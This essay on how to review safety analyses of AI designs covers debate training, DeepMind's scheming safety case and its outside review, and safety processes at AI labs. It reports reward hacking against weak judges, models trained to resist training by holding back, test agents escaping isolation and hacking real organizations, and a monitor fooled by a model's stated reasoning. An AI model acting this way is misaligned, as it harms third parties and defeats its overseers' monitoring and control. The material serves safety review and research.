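Another question in the sketch is whether debate training works in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

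The gain at the peak is small, but its size matters less than whether developers can keep it. On questions without known answers, they couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that another team ran a similar experiment with less success, and its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Neither result settles whether obfuscated arguments appear in training. In Kenton and colleagues' main setup, each debate consisted of one solution and one criticism, with no long chain of subclaims in which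 to hide a mistake.

Judges can also fail by checking the wrong thing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges assessed solutions to ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples. In at least 89% of the cases where the judges accepted a wrong answer, they had adopted the solver's rule and followed its worked examples without testing the rule on the puzzle itself.

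The evidence on human judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Accuracy did not improve after exchanges with a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers. It was highest for weighted votes across several judges, where it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

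Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both models are now old.

Debate clearly helped the people in this study, but 57.6% is not far above chance. Whether that is good enough for training depends on the kind of errors judges make. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over many debates, so they worry about judges who are wrong in the same direction.

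Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for errors of that kind. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range about 3 to 14). The study was too small to show that any one of the four tricks worked by itself.

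The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt. It may be a better estimate of the effect after training, since training also selects for whatever sways the judge. The tricks worked for either side, so an honest debater could use them, but then the verdict would depend more on rhetoric and less on who was right.

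### Exploration, other effects and high stakes

Buhl and colleagues worried most about the exploration gap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models deliberately trained to hold back can resist later training, though monitoring could detect the ones they built. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the debaters convey to the judge.

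The third and fourth claims of the safety case fail in high-stakes uses, because a single error can be disastrous and training afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.

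## Testing whether the analysis missed something

A careful, honest failure-mode analysis can still omit the failure that later does the damage. A better check than rereading the analysis is to compare it with an independent source, such as a second team's list or a record of later accidents. Rereading won't reveal a missing entry, because nothing in the text marks the gap.

### Comparing two teams' lists

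Two teams can analyse the same design separately and then compare their lists of failures. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber describe a case in which two teams found different failures in the same process, so a single list isn't enough. The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed.

Suppose team A finds 20 failures, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team A found a third of team B's failures. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 20 failures are a third of the total, so there are about 60. The two lists contain 30 different failures between them, which leaves about 30 that neither team found. In general:

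total ≈ (failures A found × failures B found) / failures both found

If 12 failures had been on both lists, the estimate would be 25, and the teams would have missed only about two.

The estimate tends to be too low, because both teams find the obvious failures and lack the same specialist knowledge. It also doesn't measure severity, so one of the two missing failures could be the worst. But if two competent teams produce lists with little overlap, neither list is close to complete.

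A pre-mortem is an easy way to get separate lists of possible failures. Each person imagines that the system has already caused a disaster and writes down, alone, how it happened. The group compares notes only afterwards, so the first person to speak doesn't influence what the others write.

### An outside review of a safety argument

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm inside the company, an AI system would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and basic situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and where it is running. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

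Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what happened when outsiders tried to break this argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. They worked in this order:

1. They studied Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and challenging safety arguments.
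2. Each of them read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They checked its purpose, scope and logic.
4. They drew a model of the system it was supposed to cover.
5. They brainstormed ways in which an AI system inside Google could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail.
6. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples to the premises.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't support its conclusion.

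Many of the problems they found were in the scope:

| Question | In the safety case | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | "Severe harm", with no threshold | Set their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| Which system? | An "AI model", with no clear boundary | Drew a system with 11 components, only one of which DeepMind had tested |
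| Used where? | "Internal deployment" | Asked whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Valid for how long? | Informally, for immediate successors within four months | Asked for measurable conditions that would end its validity |
| For which decision? | Unclear | Couldn't tell whether it had supported the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research |

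The missing end date is a serious problem because DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. An AI system is more useful when it is aware of its surroundings and good at planning, so ordinary product work could make the argument false.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. The text is about scheming, but the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The safety case supports this assumption by comparing AI systems with employees, who supposedly can't cause severe harm under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.

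The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide got through the normal checks and caused the damage.

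CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither accident shows how likely an AI system is to do something similar. But the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm has a clear exception, so it needs better support than an analogy.

Another objection is that showing the model lacks one of the two abilities may not be enough. It would be enough if severe harm really required the model to have both, but DeepMind's own systems might make up for a missing ability, for example by giving the model information about its surroundings that it couldn't have worked out itself. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that both are missing.

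### What the review added

DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness. The reviewers found that nine measured almost the same thing, which was whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence. Overall, they judged the results moderate evidence that the model couldn't do what the tests measured, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

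They reached these ratings by asking whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found this step the least useful. The two people who did it valued the close reading it required, but reported that the outputs "were not directly useful" and suggest doing it only if there is time.

Barrett and colleagues also praised the safety case. They liked its clear claim about inability, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has good aims. They called the tests thoughtful and the decision to publish them commendable, and found the paper unusually open about its structure and possible defeaters. They attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field. They applied the standard for deciding whether to release a system, so some of their criticisms would be too harsh if DeepMind meant the paper only as research.

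DeepMind's Mary Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review doesn't report a response to its findings.

The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten of them as doubts that DeepMind had already raised, so the reviewers doubled the list. Several of their additions concern the difference between a model tested alone and the same model connected to tools, memory and people. The overlap of ten can't be used in the formula for two teams, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before writing their own.

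The reviewers' pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the later findings. They write that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. At the end, they reread those first notes and found four significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be partly able to do it.

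### A listed scenario and some real incidents

One scenario in the review starts with an employee's mistake. A safety researcher tests an AI agent in a sandbox that should be sealed off but has unrestricted internet access and a powerful company account. The agent takes valuable internal data and credentials and establishes itself outside the company's control. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible and noted that stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but weren't necessary.

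Similar mistakes soon came to light. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January 2026. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

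In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The Google incident is a closer match because the reviewers had examined Google's safety case. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, the month after the review appeared. Gemini's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and again nobody had meant the model to have internet access.

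These incidents support the reviewers' points that test environments get misconfigured this way and that a model can then do real damage without hiding anything. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four cases.

The rest of the scenario didn't happen. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems, and no model copied itself to the outside. The known damage was far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The incidents also don't refute DeepMind's narrower claim about scheming, because the models were pursuing the tasks people gave them.

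The match isn't good evidence of foresight either, because the review describes so many possible failures that one could easily resemble a later incident. Anthropic's earliest incident also took place three months before the review came out, although nobody had noticed it yet. A fairer test would be to count how many of a given year's serious incidents an earlier analysis had listed.

The scenario was too narrow in placing the mistake inside the developer's own sandbox. An outside firm, Irregular, had built or run the tests in which models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta got out. Sabin cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. An analysis limited to one company would miss this common-cause failure across several companies.

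Closing accidental connections wouldn't have prevented every incident that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in a test where the institute had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI's models, in another case, got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An analyst who listed only misconfigured sandboxes would have missed these two other routes to much the same harm.

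### When the first explanation is wrong

Analysts can also miss something when they explain why a failure happened. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might be causing harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

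The July search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had also missed a set of transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The tests before release hadn't warned of any of this. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. Once the researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic cautions that these rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the test actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the failure was easy to reproduce afterwards, and the earlier tests missed it because nobody had thought of the situation.

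### What reviewers get to see

The DeepMind reviewers worked from published documents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with more access. In an earlier review of a pilot report, METR found that the report didn't make clear which tasks it meant when it claimed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that some conclusions based on this claim might be overconfident.

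METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

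With that access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to separate those two judgements.

A developer's right to veto the publication of a review matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell whether it blocked others. Reviewers should at least publish the terms of the review, as METR did.

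Some safety engineers think even a thorough review of the finished argument comes too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI rely mostly on the developer having tested the system and found no problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety argument written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

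The history of Mythos 5 supports this criticism. Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra training on respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. A reviewer who saw only the final test scores would have had little reason to ask about that choice.

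### When AI systems write the analysis

AI systems are likely to write a growing share of safety analyses. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead developers to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

The argument starts from tasks that are hard to supervise, where no clear test of success exists and human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. One example is deciding what an honesty test shows about a far more capable system. If people reward AI systems for work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who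 has only ever checked human work might not think to look at file names.

Combining individually correct results can also introduce errors. Suppose you initially think a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Ten studies then each produce a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten only repeat the same information, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the system is dangerous.

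Studies usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. Suppose they are independent except for one shared assumption, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the results are worthless. The chance of danger is then about 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. Reading each study more carefully wouldn't reveal this risk. AI systems with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce more studies than anyone can check for connections.

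Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The disagreement is over whether safety research can correct itself in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues think it can't, because a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

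How much a missed error matters depends on how people use the analysis. The mistake in the first prover-estimator theorem did no known harm, because nobody had released a system that relied on it. There is time to correct such mistakes while a design is still on paper. The concern is much stronger for an analysis that a company finishes a week before a release, and weaker for failures that a computer can confirm, such as a crash or a gap in a formal proof. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often undetected errors occur, so their paper gives a reason to check AI-written analysis differently but doesn't measure how bad it is.

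A second AI system helps as a reviewer only if it doesn't simply accept the first one's explanation. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer of a safety analysis could similarly look at the data and form a view before reading the author's interpretation.

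### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Find out which decision the analysis supports.** If it is exploratory research, review it as research, and object if anyone later cites it to justify a release.
2. **Restate the main claim with every term defined.** If you have to invent a threshold for the harm, record that as a finding.
3. **Compare what the developers tested with what people will use.** Include tools, memory, human overseers and any outside firm that builds or runs part of the system.
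4. **Write your own list of failures before you read theirs.** Have each reviewer do this alone, then use the overlap to estimate how many failures are still missing.
5. **Look for a counterexample to every "harm requires X".** Accidents in other industries count.
6. **Open the sources behind the most important premises.** One paper that DeepMind cited on the need for situational awareness also describes failures that don't need it.
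7. **Count how many of the tests are really different.** Then ask whether the same results would be likely if the claim were false.
8. **Check the simplest conditions directly.** If the sandbox is supposed to be offline, try to reach the internet from inside it.
9. **Ask what would make the analysis out of date.** "A new model" is too vague. Ask for a test result, a new tool or a new group of users that would reopen it.
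10. **Ask who accepted each remaining risk, and why.** An unanswered defeater with no name beside it is unfinished work.
11. **Ask which safety measures the developers considered and left out.** Test scores won't show this.
12. **Find out which parts AI systems wrote or checked.** Note where the author and the reviewer were the same model, and have a person or a different model examine the evidence without the explanation.
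13. **Publish the terms of the review.** State what you could see, who paid, and whether the developer could edit or block the result.
14. **Return to your first notes before you finish.** Follow up the doubts you dropped, or list them as open.

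## Using the results to set expectations and direct research

Most people who hear about a safety design will read the abstract or the announcement and never open the analysis. The conditions that matter most therefore belong there, next to the claim they limit. Here are two ways to announce the trading quantilizer:

> We prove that our trading system is safe.

> If human traders would cause a crash with probability at most one in 100 million per trade, our system would do so with probability at most one in a million. We could not confirm the figure for human traders, and the limit doesn't cover harm that several trades cause together.

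The second is much longer, but a regulator could use it. An abstract has room for only two or three conditions, so the best ones to include are those most likely to be false and those readers wouldn't guess. Readers will probably assume that the proof depends on working hardware, but they probably won't guess that it covers only one trade at a time.

In the abstract, Bensalem and colleagues list the three main gaps in their work. Nobody yet knows how to estimate their probabilities from runs that aren't independent, how to keep a contract valid as the surroundings change, or how to extend the approach to several agents. Only in the introduction do they add a fourth open problem and explain that by "guarantee" they mean a limit on a probability, not a proof that something never happens.

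### What people may rely on, and until when

A user or regulator also needs to know what the claim permits them to do, and what would end that permission. Bensalem and colleagues handle this with an *operational design domain*, the set of situations in which the system is certified to act. For their care robot, the domain covers the building's layout, what the sensors can detect, the time of day, who is in the room, who has authorised the task, and social rules such as privacy. The guarantees lapse outside the domain, even if the robot can physically carry on.

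A claim can also narrow without lapsing completely. In one example, a corridor is badly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. A clinical procedure is under way in one of the three rooms, so the robot skips that room and visits the other two.

Different readers need different permissions. For the quantilizer they might look like this:

| Reader | May rely on | Should stop when |
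|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | The limit of one in a million for a single trade | It retrains the source or gives the system a new tool |
| Regulator | A total risk of at most about 1% a year for 10,000 separate trades | The firm trades more often, or a second firm starts using the system |
| Researcher | The proof for exact selection | Somebody finds a mistake in the proof |

Each event in the last column is something a person could notice. An entry like "when the source becomes unsafe" would be accurate but useless, because nobody would know when it had happened.

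### Turning failures into questions

"The judges may share a bias" is only a worry until somebody decides what to measure. To turn a failure into research, an analyst needs a question, a test that could answer it, and a result that would change the plan. Here is one for each of the three designs:

| Failure | Question | Test | Result that would end or redirect the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Scientist AI's data don't reveal a hazard | Can a predictor recognise hazards that people discovered later? | Train it on old records and ask about 50 hazards found since | It gives most of them a probability below 1% |
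| A gatekeeper's world model is sound but too broad | Does it still approve useful actions? | Run it on a month of recorded actions from a real plant | It refuses more than half of the harmless ones |
| Arguments in a debate are too delicate | How many useful questions have stable arguments? | Ask experts to break down 100 research questions | Fewer than 20 have a ρ below 10 |

The thresholds are only examples. A team should choose its own before it runs the test, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to discount a bad result. A team that has spent three years on a design can nearly always think of one more repair. Sometimes a proof settles whether a repair is possible, as when Li and colleagues showed that no debate protocol of the usual kind could avoid the burden of delicate arguments.

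Fixing some failures doesn't require new research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. If a sandbox was online because nobody checked the connection, the developers need a checking procedure and someone responsible for it.

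### Which question comes first

For a design that the team intends to keep, the questions can be ranked by how much risk each condition contributes, which is the product of the two chances below. Suppose a guarantee has three conditions:

| Condition | Chance it is false | Chance of harm if it is false | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
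| C | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Condition C is the most likely to be false but matters least. Condition B deserves the most work, although people are most confident in it.

If the team doesn't yet know whether the design is worth keeping, the time each test takes matters more. Suppose one test takes a month and has a 20% chance of ending the project, while another takes a year and has a 50% chance. Running the short test first takes 1 + (0.8 × 12) = 10.6 months on average, while running the long one first takes 12 + (0.5 × 1) = 12.5 months. The short test should go first, even though the long one is more likely to end the project.

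A funder choosing among several designs should also give extra weight to questions that apply to more than one of them. In Dung and Mai's comparison, dangerous generalization threatened six of the seven techniques, so progress on it would be useful even if most of those techniques failed. The Singapore report is meant to guide funding in this way, and its priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Its executive summary doesn't specify what result should end support for a line of research, so a funder who uses the report would have to set that criterion.

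### Worth funding, or fit to deploy

An open failure is often a reason to fund work on a design as well as a reason not to deploy it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. That could easily justify funding the research, because success would be worth a great deal and failure would waste only money and time. But it would be reckless to deploy a powerful system whose safety argument had a 10% chance of being right.

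Conversely, a simple gatekeeper for one chemical tank may be fit to use even though researchers have nothing left to learn from it. Problems arise when people confuse fitness for use with research value, for example when a company cites a grant or a published theorem as evidence that its product is safe.

OpenAI now asks for evidence at several points before release. In August 2026, after its models had escaped isolation and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation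 before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

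| Stage | What the model can reach | What its safety mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public's tasks and data | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

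The safety argument depends on different conditions in each row. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolating the model. That argument stops holding once staff connect the model to Slack, and OpenAI then needs a new one. Before connecting it, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Outside organizations also test its most capable models before public release.

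An incident on 20 September shows why a plan to halt a system should state how long the halt will take. An agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job didn't stop until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control itself fails, so that failure leaves the system in a safe state.

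The weak point is that OpenAI's own leaders make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A failed safety case therefore doesn't stop anything by itself. If OpenAI published the required standard before each review, outsiders could at least see when its leaders had overruled the evidence.

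### When no full guarantee is possible

Every guarantee for proposed AI safety designs has conditions, and some of those conditions will never be certain to hold. Researchers disagree about what should follow from this.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that general guarantees are out of reach and wouldn't be enough if we had them. The first claim rests on results from computer science. No procedure can check every interesting property of every program. Even for common neural networks, checking simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take impossibly long in the worst case. Monitoring has limits too, since researchers have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A system that fails only once in ten million uses would still fail about 100 times a day if it were used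 a billion times a day.

Second, a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Großmann describes a small hacking group that would normally give up on an unfamiliar target. An AI system explains the target's architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable alone, but together they make the break-in possible. In one experiment that Großmann cites, organizations of AI agents reached business goals more effectively than single agents, but followed ethical principles less well. Großmann concludes that money should go now into making institutions more resilient, watching how AI affects society, and keeping people accountable for the agents they use.

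The computer-science results are weaker support than they seem, because they concern the worst case. No method can check every program, but Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries, which are ordinary programs. Großmann accepts that narrow problems can have solutions. The argument about interactions is harder to answer, because proofs about a thousand separate agents don't cover what the agents do to one another or what people do with the agents' help.

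A more permissive view comes from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who write about robots that keep learning after people start using them. They agree that full alignment is impossible and ask which remaining risks a society can accept. Their model is a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the heights low and the ground soft. The remaining risk is acceptable if it meets three requirements:

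- It is *limited*. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, but also on how many people it could reach, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can undo it, and whether small harms could add up.
- It is *justified*. A small risk may still be unfair if it all falls on workers or patients who had no say and can't get compensation.
- The judgement is *modifiable*. Hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so equipment that was once safe needs a second look.

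The best argument for this view is that somebody has to decide anyway. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't fully settle how to judge that. Van Lier and colleagues propose a method that considers who bears the risk. They would introduce robots in steps, as in a medical trial, and stop if the risk could no longer be limited or justified.

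Revision works only if people can still make changes after a failure. It suits a care robot that might drop a tray, but it doesn't help with an irreversible catastrophe, and van Lier and colleagues themselves say that a low probability doesn't make such a harm acceptable. For the most dangerous systems, their view could easily lead to a decision not to deploy.

Others would invest heavily in conditional guarantees even though these will never cover everything. Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone can't cover an open-ended range of failures, whereas a contract at least defines where it applies, and the system can hand over to a person outside that range. They cite a test of 16 agents in which none scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored much lower for their actions (30.4%) than for what they wrote (68.4%). By contrast, a tool that enforces formal rules on an agent's actions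 achieved perfect compliance in retail and airline tests. The comparison is loose, since the tests were different and the agents predate current models. But proofs are also getting much easier to produce, and a conditional guarantee is useful even when it fails, because investigators have a short list of conditions to check.

Großmann replies that an accurate enough world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. Bensalem and colleagues list open problems, including changing surroundings and multiple agents, that are much the same as the ones Großmann thinks will defeat the approach.

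How much to invest in conditional guarantees therefore depends largely on how much of the expected harm arises where people can check the conditions. If the share is 80%, perfect guarantees could remove up to that much of the harm. If it is 10%, most of the money should go elsewhere. Nobody has measured this share, but it clearly varies. It is probably high for a power-grid controller, where heavy investment makes sense, and low for thousands of agents trading and negotiating with one another, where Großmann's resilience measures make more sense. The Singapore report supports both approaches: it keeps verification among its research topics, and this year it made society's resilience a separate pillar because efforts to prevent harm had fallen short.

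### Caveats that change nothing

"Our method may not work in every setting" is true of every published method. *BAGELS* (2025), a paper on extracting and generating limitations sections automatically, notes that some limitations are hedges, which are safer for the authors but don't make the research clearer. A simple test of a caveat is whether any reader would act differently without it. "Don't rely on this limit after retraining the source" passes this test, but "Further research is needed" doesn't.

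Describing a failure precisely can make things worse if nobody acts on it. Readers may assume that the developers have dealt with a problem they know so well, and after an accident the developers can point out that they warned everyone. Van Lier and colleagues don't accept disclosure alone as a justification. Developers who disclose a gap in their knowledge also have to act on it, by testing more, narrowing the conditions of use or strengthening the safeguards. If they still can't credibly limit the risk, they shouldn't deploy the system.

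### When candour looks like weakness

Authors have an obvious reason to write vague caveats, since precise ones can be used against them. In interviews for *REAL ML* (2022), a study of how machine-learning researchers discuss limitations, one researcher admitted to disclosing only a few known limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another usually listed only three or four. A third thought disclosure was important but worried that a long list would make the work seem less valuable.

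Conferences have tried to remove this penalty. NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors and told reviewers that openness about limitations should be "rewarded, rather than punished". In its 2022 guidelines, NeurIPS acknowledged that authors may fear rejection and promised to instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". It added that the outcome may be worse for authors if reviewers find a limitation that the paper doesn't mention. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language technology, uses the same wording, and NeurIPS repeated the principle in its 2026 reviewing guidelines.

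The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. A reviewer who thinks less of a paper because it lists many failures can give another reason for rejecting it. The rule also doesn't apply to investors, journalists or competitors.

Reviewers could do better by checking how complete a list of failures is instead of how long it is. Suppose one design lists 20 failures and another lists three, and an outside team that spends a week on each finds one new failure in the first and nine in the second. The short list looks like the result of a short search, and the long one deserves more trust. Reviewers still have to consider how serious the failures are, since one fatal flaw matters more than 20 small ones.

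Companies also need to protect employees who are candid about failures, because the people who know about a failure often don't decide what to publish. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the internal safety group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. This helps employees raise problems, but the company still makes the final decision. Funders and regulators can go further by requiring the same scope statement from every applicant, so that nobody can make a proposal look stronger by leaving out the conditions.
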